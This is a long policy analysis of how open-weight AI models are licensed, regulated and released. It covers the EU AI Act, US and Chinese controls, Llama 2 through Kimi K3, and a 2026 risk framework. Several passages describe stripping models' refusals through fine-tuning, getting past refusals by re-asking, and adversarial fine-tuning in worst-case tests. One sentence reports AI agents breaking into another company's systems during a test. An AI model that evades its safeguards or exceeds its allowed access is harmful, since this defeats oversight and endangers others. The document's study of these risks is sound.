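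A developer that publishes weights can't check its users' identities or limit their fine-tuning, so it can follow these rules only if the model needs no restrictions. The rules for the period after deployment work even less well for open models. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to repeat a short risk assessment regularly, perhaps every three months, and to tighten access or withdraw the model if they found a new danger. The developer of an open model could do the assessment, but it could not restrict or withdraw copies that people had already downloaded. Those copies would still work even if a regulator fined the developer and revoked its licence.

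In practice, a licensing agency would get only one chance to decide about an open model. Anderljung and colleagues recommended waiting to open-source frontier models until doing so "appears sufficiently safe", much as security researchers keep a software flaw secret until the manufacturer has fixed it. They still thought that publishing models could be "an important public good". They also proposed judging dangerous abilities by a test much like the later marginal-risk test. In testimony that they quote, Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, wanted the government to be able to say that tools above a certain size and capability "can't be freely shared around the world".

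Licensing one developer might only delay the spread of a capability. Anderljung and colleagues noted that other groups commonly reproduced or improved on a new result within one or two years, even when its owner offered the model only through an API. A strong example was AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which an open group reproduced in about two years. They also listed a weaker example, Alpaca, as an attempt to recreate ChatGPT within about three months, but admitted in a footnote that the method did not match the larger model's abilities.

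### Howard's case against controlling models

Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, who had given Anderljung and colleagues feedback on their paper, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that their proposed rules could make a catastrophe more likely. His public reply grew out of a critical review of the paper. He compared a foundation model to a computer or a pen. Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose tool will never do harm, so a regulator that insists on a guarantee has to keep the model itself from the public and allow only a narrow service such as ChatGPT.

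People inside the company would still have full access to the model. They could fine-tune it for any purpose, study its internals and use it to build a better one, so their lead over everyone else would grow. If AI became extremely powerful, Howard expected others to seek the same access by stealing, bribing or spending the roughly $100 million he thought it cost to train such a model. Rich and ruthless people would then control the most powerful technology in history, and everyone else would lack the tools to defend themselves. If AI never became that powerful, he thought, the rules would be unnecessary and might let a few companies capture a valuable market.

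Howard wanted governments to regulate what people do with models. Anyone who caused harm with a model would be liable, but its maker usually would not be. Anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure, such as a chemical laboratory, would have to disclose it and in some cases pass a safety check first. Governments would also strengthen that infrastructure. Making every machine that prints DNA safe would be a big job, he wrote, but smaller and less invasive than restricting the world's computers.

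The argument about power is his strongest. A training licence might require a company to guard its weights well, but Anderljung and colleagues wrote much more about who else might obtain a model than about what its owner could do with it. Independent audits would help, but finding a danger does not give the public any way to defend itself.

Liability is a good rule for hospitals, banks and employers, which courts can find and which can pay damages, but a poor one for an anonymous criminal with a copy of the weights. No damages could make up for an epidemic. Howard also argued that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity", because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. Howard could reply that testing a model counts as using it, but his rules for use would then have to cover what laboratories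 do before release, which is much of what a training licence is for.

Howard believed that limits on training compute could not be enforced without monitoring everybody's computers, since gamers could pool their graphics cards over the internet. Matching GPT-4's training compute would take about 37 million hours on GPUs like those Meta used for LLaMA. If a gaming card did a tenth as much useful work, a million volunteers running their cards for ten hours a night would need 37 nights. But this assumes that no time is lost to communication, and machines training a model together must constantly exchange enormous amounts of data, which home connections carry slowly. BLOOM, LLaMA, Falcon and DeepSeek-V3 all came from dedicated computing centres, which a regulator can find.

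He also said society had time to wait, citing an estimate that the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 was below 1%. That estimate already looks far too confident.

### Whether an exemption would have helped

A threshold that exempts smaller models largely answers the complaint that licences would be too expensive for small developers. If a licence cost $5 million in audits and legal fees, it would add about 7% to the $75 million needed to rent GPT-4's compute at the price used earlier, but 250% to the $2 million for the largest LLaMA. If the threshold exempted LLaMA, its developer would not have to pay for a licence.

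The objection that licensing favours incumbents is harder to dismiss. A newcomer would face the full burden of licensing just as its models became good enough to compete with those of the leading companies, which would already have licences and staff experienced in keeping them. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that regulation can strengthen incumbents, and suggested subsidies for smaller organisations. Subsidies could cover the cost of applying, but they would not shorten the months of waiting for a decision while a rival sells its product.

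Howard's main argument was about who controls the most powerful models, and those would still need a licence. Exempting weaker models therefore does little to address the imbalance of power that worried him.

The exemption is also a problem for supporters of licensing, especially if it is based on compute. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would exempt the largest Llama 3.1 model, which Meta trained with less than half that amount, and DeepSeek's V3, which used a thirtieth of it and scored slightly higher than GPT-4 on MMLU. Testing for dangerous abilities, as Altman preferred, would avoid this problem, and the agency could test the trained model before licensing its deployment. But an American agency could not refuse a licence to a Chinese company such as Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 has the kind of hacking ability that Anderljung and colleagues worried about. That would require an international authority like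 the one OpenAI proposed, which governments have not created.

### The appeals to the European Parliament

The European Union was closer to passing a law. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act covered AI systems in high-risk uses, so it applied to models only if someone built them into such a system. The Council, which represents national governments, then added general-purpose AI, including open-source software. Open Future's *Concerns Over the Impact of the AI Act on Open-Source R&D* (2023) complained that neither text recognised open AI as a separate category.

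By April 2023, members of the European Parliament had drafted an exemption for open-source AI that excluded general-purpose models, the kind in dispute. Eight organisations, including Hugging Face, GitHub, LAION and EleutherAI, asked the Parliament's negotiators to remove that exclusion. In their letter, Open Future's *Open source community letter to the rapporteurs* (2023), they accepted that the AI Act should cover open systems in commercial or high-risk use.

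LAION wrote a separate letter that month, with the support of well-known researchers such as Jürgen Schmidhuber and Bernhard Schölkopf. *An Open Letter to the European Parliament* warned that treating every foundation model as high-risk could make open ones "difficult or impossible" to develop in Europe, leaving the continent dependent on a few foreign companies. It asked the Parliament to exempt open models, where appropriate, from rules meant for hosted services, and repeated LAION's request for public supercomputers.

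The Parliament kept the clause in the position it adopted in June. In July, six of the organisations explained in EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* which of the proposed duties a volunteer project could not meet. Developers would have to run a quality management system, which usually requires a definite product and staff who know the law. They would have to log the energy used in training, which only the owner of the computing cluster can measure accurately. They would also have to keep documents for ten years, but EleutherAI had been an informal volunteer group for nearly three years before it became a legal entity.

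These objections were practical and mostly convincing, but the organisations' case against independent audits was weaker. They called audits unnecessary for many models, partly because outsiders can examine an open model anyway. They had a good example in Lensa, an app that turned photographs into flattering portraits. It had produced sexualised images of women, and a reporter traced the problem to particular pictures in the public dataset behind Stable Diffusion. But outsiders examine what interests them, and without an audit nobody is responsible for checking the rest.

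The six organisations proposed basic duties for all foundation models rather than asking for a complete exemption. These duties covered transparency, data governance, documentation and risk assessment, with heavier ones for models that were commercially deployed or crossed some threshold. Legislators adopted a similar structure, and in one respect were more generous to open developers than the organisations had asked.

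### Open models under the AI Act

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. No developer needs a licence to train or publish a model. According to the European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the text as of July 2026, every developer must write technical documentation for the authorities, provide information to companies that build on its model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of qualifying open models do not have to provide the technical documentation or the information for other companies. Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* lists three more exemptions elsewhere in the Act. One is that developers of open models outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there.

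| Duty | Closed model | Qualifying open model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU, if the developer is outside it | Yes | No | Yes |
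| Notifying the Commission and managing safety and security | No | No | Yes |

To qualify for the EU's open-source exemptions, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model. CADE Project's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* reports that the developer also may not charge for the model. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* explains that a licence lacking any one of these four rights does not count as open source under the Commission's guidelines. Meta's restrictive terms for Llama would therefore be a problem. Even BLOOM might fail a strict reading, because its licence forbids certain uses.

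The European definition is looser in one respect than the one Rogers had proposed for scientific baselines, because it does not require the developer to release the training data or the training code. A model can therefore count as open source in Europe even if nobody outside the company could rebuild it. The Act partly makes up for this by still requiring a copyright policy and a summary of the training content. Its preamble justifies keeping these requirements on the grounds that an open release may reveal little about the training data.

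By the same reasoning, the exemption from technical documentation is hard to defend. That documentation covers how the developer trained and tested the model, which nobody can work out from the weights. A regulator may therefore be entitled to less information about how an open model was made than about how a closed one was. Volunteers needed relief from burdensome paperwork, but rich companies can use the exemption too. The July 2023 paper had also accepted documentation as a basic duty for everyone.

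### What crossing 10²⁵ FLOP changes

The exemptions end when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Commission presumes that a model has the necessary "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The developer of an open model above that threshold has to write all the documentation. It also has to notify the Commission and take steps to make the model safe and secure, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

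By the estimates given earlier, training GPT-4 took about 2.2 times the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the largest Llama 3.1 model took 3.8 times. Falcon-180B took 38% of it and DeepSeek-V3 33%. The threshold therefore misses efficient models, as the pause letter's threshold would have. Under the Act, the Commission can decide that a model below the threshold has capabilities equivalent to those above it, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The Commission must also update the threshold when necessary, but it was still 10²⁵ FLOP in July 2026.

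Howard's fear that the Act "may effectively ban open source foundation models" has not come true. A developer can still publish a model with systemic risk if it deals with the risks adequately, but some of the developer's duties are hard to apply to open weights. It must track serious incidents, although it cannot see what people do with their copies, and protect the model against theft, which is pointless once anyone can download it. The useful work has to happen before release, as it would under a deployment licence, except that the developer decides whether to release the model, under the Commission's supervision.

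People who modify a model can also become responsible for it. CADE Project reports that, under the guidelines, this applies to those who use more than a third of the original training compute. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than 20 times the compute used to train the largest LLaMA. The threshold sensibly exempts a hospital or a student who fine-tunes an open model, but it also exempts someone who spends an afternoon removing the model's refusals, which may change its risks more than a great deal of ordinary training would. The guidelines are not legally binding, so a court could take a different view.

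The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and for the first time dealt directly with an abuse in which open models play a large part. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits AI systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. It also prohibits systems that foreseeably produce such material if the provider has not taken reasonable precautions, which can include cleaning the training data and training the model to refuse. The regulation also prohibits deliberately using AI to make the material, so it covers use, as Howard wanted, as well as the product.

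When people get around the precautions, the provider has to take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it distributed the system, "such as open-source releases". Legislators evidently understood that a developer cannot repair copies it does not control. They also asked providers to expect circumvention only where it needs no "significant technical modification". It is unclear whether adding a small file of LoRA weights, which a hobbyist can train at home, counts as significant. If it does, developers of open image models have little to worry about, but otherwise they may have to clean their training data, because refusals are easy to remove.

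### From reporting to an informal licence in the United States

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to report to the government if they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure that Anderljung and colleagues had mentioned. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. Companies had to disclose who owned the weights, how the weights were protected, and how the model had performed in safety tests. They did not need permission to train or publish a model.

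The order also told the Commerce Department to study models whose weights were widely available. The department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, received public comments, including OpenAI's, and published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* in July 2024. The NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence to restrict open weights at that time or to rule out restrictions permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence about marginal risk, decide in advance which findings would be worrying, and act if they appeared.

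This was a reasonable answer to weak evidence, but it depended on continued monitoring. On 20 January 2025, less than six months after the NTIA's report, President Trump revoked Biden's order, ending the duty to report large training runs. In May, Altman testified before the Senate again. Fortune (2025) described his testimony as "worlds away" from his appearance in 2023, when he had asked for a licensing agency. This time he told the senators that America needed to keep doing what had worked for so long.

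Export controls were even more lenient toward open weights. A week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights, following a long-standing American rule that export controls do not cover published technology. The exemption was logical, since requiring a licence to send a file abroad is pointless when foreigners can already download it, but it also allowed a company to avoid the controls by publishing its model's weights. The Trump administration abandoned the new controls in May 2025.

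In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government now has one in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and they returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

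The 30 days before release matter far more for an open model than for a closed one, because the department could not have withdrawn weights once they were published. Under a voluntary framework, though, the developer can decline to offer those 30 days. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, which makes it hard to know how officials would handle a powerful open model. Howard had warned against a licensing board with the final say over who could build the best AI. Officials who decide case by case, under rules that outsiders cannot read, have some of that power with less accountability.

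### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some involving models, agents and computing clusters. Several of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so these controls could have more effect than any American or European rule on what people elsewhere can download. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim of the controls was to prevent misuse.

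The exemption protects models such as GLM-5.3, which anyone can already download. A company that wants to publish a new model has less certainty, because the model is not yet public when the company decides whether to release it. The draft provides for simplified licensing of open-source exports, which suggests that the first release of a restricted model could still need official permission. If so, China would have something close to the deployment licence that Anderljung and colleagues described, though its purposes would include trade and national advantage as well as safety.

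The draft covers deploying a restricted model abroad, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through websites, apps or APIs. A Chinese company could therefore find it simpler to sell hosted access to its best model than to publish the weights. The AI Act, by contrast, gives the developer of a smaller model a reason to publish. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

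## Release norms from Llama 2 to December 2026

While legislators argued about licences, developers decided for themselves which models to publish and what to test beforehand. On 18 July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, the successor to the leaked LLaMA, this time allowing companies to use the weights commercially.

### Llama 2

Llama 2 came in three sizes, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Meta published each size as a base model, which only continues a text, and as a chat model trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Llama 2* that Meta also trained a version with 34 billion parameters, but delayed its release because they had not had enough time to test it.

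More than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law, had tried to get forbidden answers out of the chat models. Meta reported that the number of successful prompts each tester found per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45 for the smallest model over several rounds of testing and retraining. Testers also asked for help with nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Meta described the findings on these topics as marginal and said it had dealt with them.

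These tests are little guide to what someone could do by modifying the model. That person could start with the base model in the same release, which had not been trained to refuse requests, or undo that training in the chat model. Within months, Gopal and colleagues used a copy of the largest Llama 2 model without safeguards for their influenza exercise.

Llama 2 was easier to get than LLaMA, but Meta was less open about its training data. Meta had listed LLaMA's data sources and how much each contributed. For Llama 2, it disclosed only that the 2 trillion tokens came from a new mix of publicly available sources and included no data from Meta's own products.

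Meta still advertised the model as open source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of the term, objected within days because an open-source licence may not exclude particular people or purposes, and Llama 2's licence excluded both. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users at the time of the release needed separate permission from Meta, which affected only a handful of rivals. An acceptable-use policy prohibited a long list of purposes. Licensees also could not use the model or its output to improve any other large language model, much as OpenAI forbade its API customers to develop competitors.

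### Two proposals from October 2023

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil-society groups, set out a procedure for release decisions in its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*, published on 24 October 2023. A developer first places its model in one of three capability classes, ranging from specialised to frontier models, and then picks a type of release: open access, hosted or API access, a research release, or closed deployment in its own products. The guidance recommends practices for each combination. For frontier models, the Partnership advised developers to begin with staged or restricted access, and to consider opening a model only after they had gained confidence in managing its risks.

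A week later, on the eve of the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, Mozilla published its *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* (2023). More than 70 people initially signed it, including Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng. They accepted that people could abuse open models, but argued that people abuse proprietary technology too and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They called the idea that only tight proprietary control can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst", and warned that hasty regulation could concentrate power in a few companies.

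The two documents conflict less than their tone suggests. The Partnership did not object to publishing most models, and Mozilla's signatories wanted a range of approaches to openness rather than the publication of everything. But only the Partnership gave developers practical steps to follow. In their statement, Mozilla's signatories did not explain how to recognise a model too dangerous to publish, or say whether they thought one could exist. The Partnership's weakness was that nobody had to follow its advice. In July 2024 Meta, itself a member, published the largest Llama 3.1 model on the day it announced it, even though training the model had taken more compute than GPT-4 was estimated to have used.

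### DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Its MIT licence allows almost any use, and DeepSeek expressly permitted people to train other models on R1's output, which Meta had forbidden for Llama 2. DeepSeek also released six smaller models that it had made by training versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on R1's output.

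DeepSeek described its training method in some detail but initially reported hardly anything about safety testing. A fuller account appeared in September, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper, but by then people had been downloading the weights for eight months. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) cites that version's warnings that stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if people can get past the model's refusals, and that fine-tuning can weaken its protections further.

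In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. State of AI describes them as OpenAI's first open-weight models since GPT-2. Before the release, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a hostile user could make the larger model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method.

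They used reinforcement learning to make the model as capable as they could in two dangerous areas, biology and hacking. For biology, they gave it a web browser and trained it on tasks related to creating a threat. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They then compared the modified versions with closed models and other open ones.

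The modified gpt-oss still did worse than o3, OpenAI's leading closed model, which the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. Compared with existing open models, the modified model might slightly increase what people could do in biology. OpenAI counted these results in favour of releasing the model.

OpenAI's test of gpt-oss was a much better test for an open release than Meta's in 2023, because it measured the model an attacker might end up with. It can't rule out that somebody will later find a stronger way to modify gpt-oss, since the weights stay available while training methods improve. OpenAI itself set the level of risk it considered acceptable, ran the test and decided whether to release the model.

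### The strongest open models come from China

*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) traces the rise of Chinese open models to two shocks in late 2022. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT a month later. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, notes that the strongest open-weight models have come from Chinese laboratories since 2025, although individual positions change from month to month.

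A company can profit from publishing a model's weights even if nobody buys the model. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes a strategy like Huawei's in telecoms, in which a company gives away the weights, sells the products around them and profits from the dependence that follows. Not every Chinese company has published its best models. Alibaba, for example, had kept its flagship Max models closed.

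Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, sixteen times as many as BLOOM. Within a day it replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a leaderboard for frontend coding (programming the parts of a website that users see), the first Chinese model to do so, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Moonshot uploaded the weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule.

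Hardly anyone can run Kimi K3 at home, because even at four bits per parameter its weights take up 1.4 terabytes, enough to fill 18 data-centre GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The model uses only 16 of its 896 "experts", or specialised parts, for each token, which saves computation, but the computer still has to store all of them. A university, a mid-sized company or a well-funded criminal group could rent such a machine.

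### How far open models trail

The day after Moonshot's announcement, AISI published its first public estimate of the distance between open and closed models in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses a simple measure:

lag = release date of the open model − release date of the closed model that performs about as well

AISI calculated this in two ways. It first gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a program does without its source code. Someone with a technical background but little security experience could do eighteen of them, while eight required at least ten years in the field. The models got five attempts at each task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier.

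For the other comparison, AISI built simulated networks and let the models attack them without human help. One attack had 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it comes from only a few simulations. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long plan rather than because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step.

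AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results do not show that either kind of model could break into a well-protected company. AISI thought it had slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

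Safeguards barely affected the tests. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI got past the refusals by asking again. The open models were also much cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28.

Open models can trail closed ones by only months and still be much less capable. By the time GLM-5.2 matched the closed models of February, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both from April, had made two of the biggest jumps AISI had ever measured. AISI declined to predict whether open models would repeat those jumps as quickly, but Anthropic's later findings on GLM-5.3 suggest that at least one open model could.

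The lag also depends on the skill being measured. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3 together. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it was the strongest open-weight model yet on offensive cyber tasks, ahead of GLM-5.2, but far behind the leading American models. It failed at the hardest level of exploits in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. Yet Kimi K3 had just beaten every rival at frontend coding. Developers and regulators therefore need a separate measurement for each danger to judge whether a release is dangerous, and AISI published one only for hacking.

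### The dispute of July 2026

Kimi K3 revived an argument inside the American government over Chinese models. On 20 July Axios reported that officials were again considering ways to keep American companies from using them. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), a summary of that report, describes regulatory pressure, limits on government purchasing and cybersecurity warnings, which could discourage their use without an outright ban.

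Some of these ideas were a year old. 观察者网's *中国AI放大招后，美政府被曝要下黑手* (2026), a fuller account of the same report from a Chinese news site, says the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which restricts trade with named foreign organisations. In the summer of 2025 the department had circulated a draft rule against Chinese open models under its supply-chain powers, but officials who feared it would stifle innovation stopped it. The White House had also considered an order letting companies use Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for data leaks. One of the officials most sympathetic to the industry had since left. An anonymous source told Axios that every three to five months a leading laboratory or one of its allies proposed banning open models.

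Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the industry letter of 24 July, replied to these reports. The first 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face, Mistral and Mozilla. They argued that open weights let a hospital or factory choose a cheap model for ordinary work, keep its own data and avoid depending on one supplier. They conceded that open release brings distinct risks, but thought defenders needed models as capable as the attackers'. They also thought relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They asked the government for cheaper access to computing power and for shared datasets and testing tools. They defended distillation as a normal technique, while accepting targeted legal action against unlawful copying from closed models.

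The safety argument resembles Mozilla's in 2023, but the commercial argument had grown. Many of the signatories sell chips, computers or hosting to people who run open models, so they had a lot to lose from a ban. OpenAI and Google did not sign at first. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, writes that their absence quickly became the focus of attention and that both signed within days. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that Anthropic was then the only frontier laboratory that had declined to sign.

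Dario Amodei responded in Anthropic's statement of 27 July. He opposed banning American companies from using Chinese open models, because a ban would address neither of the dangers that worried him most. The greater danger, he wrote, was an authoritarian government building stronger models than America's and using them for war or repression. Such a government has no need to publish its models, so stopping American businesses from using them would not reduce the danger. He also worried about criminals using models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Open weights may well increase that risk, but legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones carrying out such attacks.

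This is a convincing case against the particular ban under discussion. Amodei disagreed with the letter mainly about defence. The letter assumed that wide access to a capability helps defenders at least as much as attackers, and he thought the opposite at least as likely. In biology, he expected that a capable enough model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with common materials, whereas vaccines and other defences take years to develop and distribute. He wanted to settle the question for each model with mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks, which would apply only to sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. The tests would work worldwide only if China took part, which he thought possible because it has no interest in biological attacks either.

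Amodei did not say what should happen to an open model that fails testing. If its dangerous abilities survive in a modified copy, the only reliable remedy is to keep the weights private, at least for a while. Mandatory testing could therefore become a ban on publishing certain models, though not on all open weights. Masnick's headline accused Anthropic of wanting to ban "everything that makes them good". That overstates the effect on the many open models that would pass or be exempt, but it is partly right about those at the frontier.

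### Could a ban work, and whom would it hurt?

The government had apparently not settled the matter by November. That month, in *Where the Weight Lies*, published by the legal publication Lawfare, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) were still asking what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The answer depends on what officials want to stop. They could order large cloud companies to stop offering Chinese models and forbid government contractors to use them. Most sizeable companies would obey, since auditors, insurers and unhappy employees would make a violation risky.

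Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, calls an outright ban on downloadable models nearly impossible to enforce. The Entity List is a particularly poor tool for this because it mainly restricts what people may send to a listed company, and someone who already has the Kimi K3 weights doesn't need anything more from Moonshot. A company could also fine-tune a Chinese model, rename it and sell it as part of its own product, and its customers might never know.

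Export controls have a similar limit. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that they can still work after developers lose control of published weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are the most obvious candidate because a government can count and seize them, and a developer needs thousands of them to train the next model. However, chip controls don't affect models that have already been published.

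A ban on business use would hurt people who had done nothing wrong. The Atlantic Council points out that American startups, scientists and researchers regularly use open models, and wants the law to regulate conduct rather than code. As a rough estimate from AISI's prices, a company that spent $1,000 a month on V4-Pro for work like AISI's tasks would pay almost $45,000 for the same work with Opus 4.5. The real cost would usually be lower, because the company could look for an American open model instead, and better ones have been available since Meta published Muse Spark Open in October. Researchers who study a particular Chinese model would have no substitute. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that rules penalising open models at home would favour closed systems and leave leadership in open ones to other countries.

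Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes requiring developers of every kind of model, Chinese or American, to pass tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control before they can sell in the United States. This requirement would avoid treating a safe model as dangerous because of where it came from. It would also give Moonshot or Z.ai a commercial reason to cooperate, though a weaker one if the company earns little from American customers, and it would not keep a model that failed the tests off the internet.

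China may be the first to restrict open releases. On 8 July, nine days before Xi Jinping praised open-source AI in Shanghai, Reuters reported that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreigners' access to their best models. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026), the strictest option was to bar public release. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against reading too much into Xi's praise, because the same speech called for AI to remain secure and controllable. He thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance openness and control.

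In October, CNAS published *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an analysis of what Beijing's draft export controls mean for AI sovereignty. CNAS called the controls a potential shift in China's long embrace of open models. Sovereignty here means a country's ability to use AI without needing another country's permission. A country that uses downloaded Chinese weights in its hospitals can keep using them whatever Beijing decides, but it has no right to the next model. A poor country with no AI industry would have fewer alternatives than the United States, so it could lose the most from restrictions imposed by either Washington or Beijing.

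### The framework of November 2026

By then, the decision to publish a model had consequences for several governments, but most developers still had no agreed procedure for making it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) had proposed in February that developers release models in tiers. In November, Concordia AI and Z.ai published a six-stage framework by Tse and colleagues for open-weight models close to the frontier.

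1. **Identify the risks.** The developer considers deliberate misuse and also accidents. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards by mistake, for example, and a flaw in one popular base model can spread to thousands of products.
2. **Set thresholds.** The developer weighs the model's dangerous abilities, the people who might use them and the conditions in which they would do so against society's capacity to withstand the harm. Tse and colleagues want lower thresholds for open models than for hosted ones with the same abilities.
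3. **Analyse the risks.** Testers with full access attack the model's safeguards through fine-tuning and direct changes to the weights. They then compare the result with closed models and existing tools to estimate the marginal risk. A model stronger than the closed frontier needs the most intensive tests and an outside audit.
4. **Evaluate the release.** The developer puts the model in a green, yellow or red zone. It can publish a green model's weights in full. It should restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and suspend the release of a red one.
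5. **Reduce the risks.** The developer concentrates on measures that still work after release, such as removing dangerous material from the training data.
6. **Share responsibility.** Companies that host, adapt or build on the model need controls of their own, because the developer's controls don't reach them.

The third stage requires for every frontier open release roughly what OpenAI did for gpt-oss. Tse and colleagues also ask developers to estimate the "safety gap" before training begins:

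safety gap = dangerous ability without safeguards − dangerous ability with safeguards

Suppose a small model completes 5% of a set of dangerous tasks with its safeguards and 25% without them, a gap of 20 percentage points. A larger model with equally good refusals might complete 5% with safeguards and 70% without. The two would look equally safe in the kind of test Meta reported for Llama 2, but publishing the larger one would help attackers far more. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap widens as models grow.

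Tse and colleagues acknowledge that little protects a model after release. Fine-tuning a model on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone the best methods for making it "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Filtering the training data gives longer-lasting protection, but someone can still give the model a dangerous document and ask for help with it. Tse and colleagues also describe how a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered copy for people without those skills to download.

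The thresholds are the weakest part. Tse and colleagues recommend an overall judgement instead of a separate test for each factor, so two careful developers could put the same model in different zones. They also make the threshold depend on the resilience of "the receiving society", but published weights are available to every society at once. A release that a country with good cyber defences could withstand might do serious damage in one whose hospitals run old software. A cautious developer would have to judge the release by the least prepared country it could plausibly affect.

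Tse and colleagues also treat loss of control unevenly. They leave it out of the first stage because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse, yet in the fourth stage it is one of the red lines that would suspend a release. It seems to belong in the first stage too, because an owner can shut down a misbehaving agent on its own servers but not one that others run from released weights.

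The table compares the procedure with the Partnership on AI's original advice.

| | Partnership on AI, October 2023 | Concordia AI and Z.ai, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Foundation models, open and closed | Open-weight models near the frontier |
| Basis for the decision | The model's class of capability and the type of release | Tests of the model after hostile modification, its marginal risk and society's defences |
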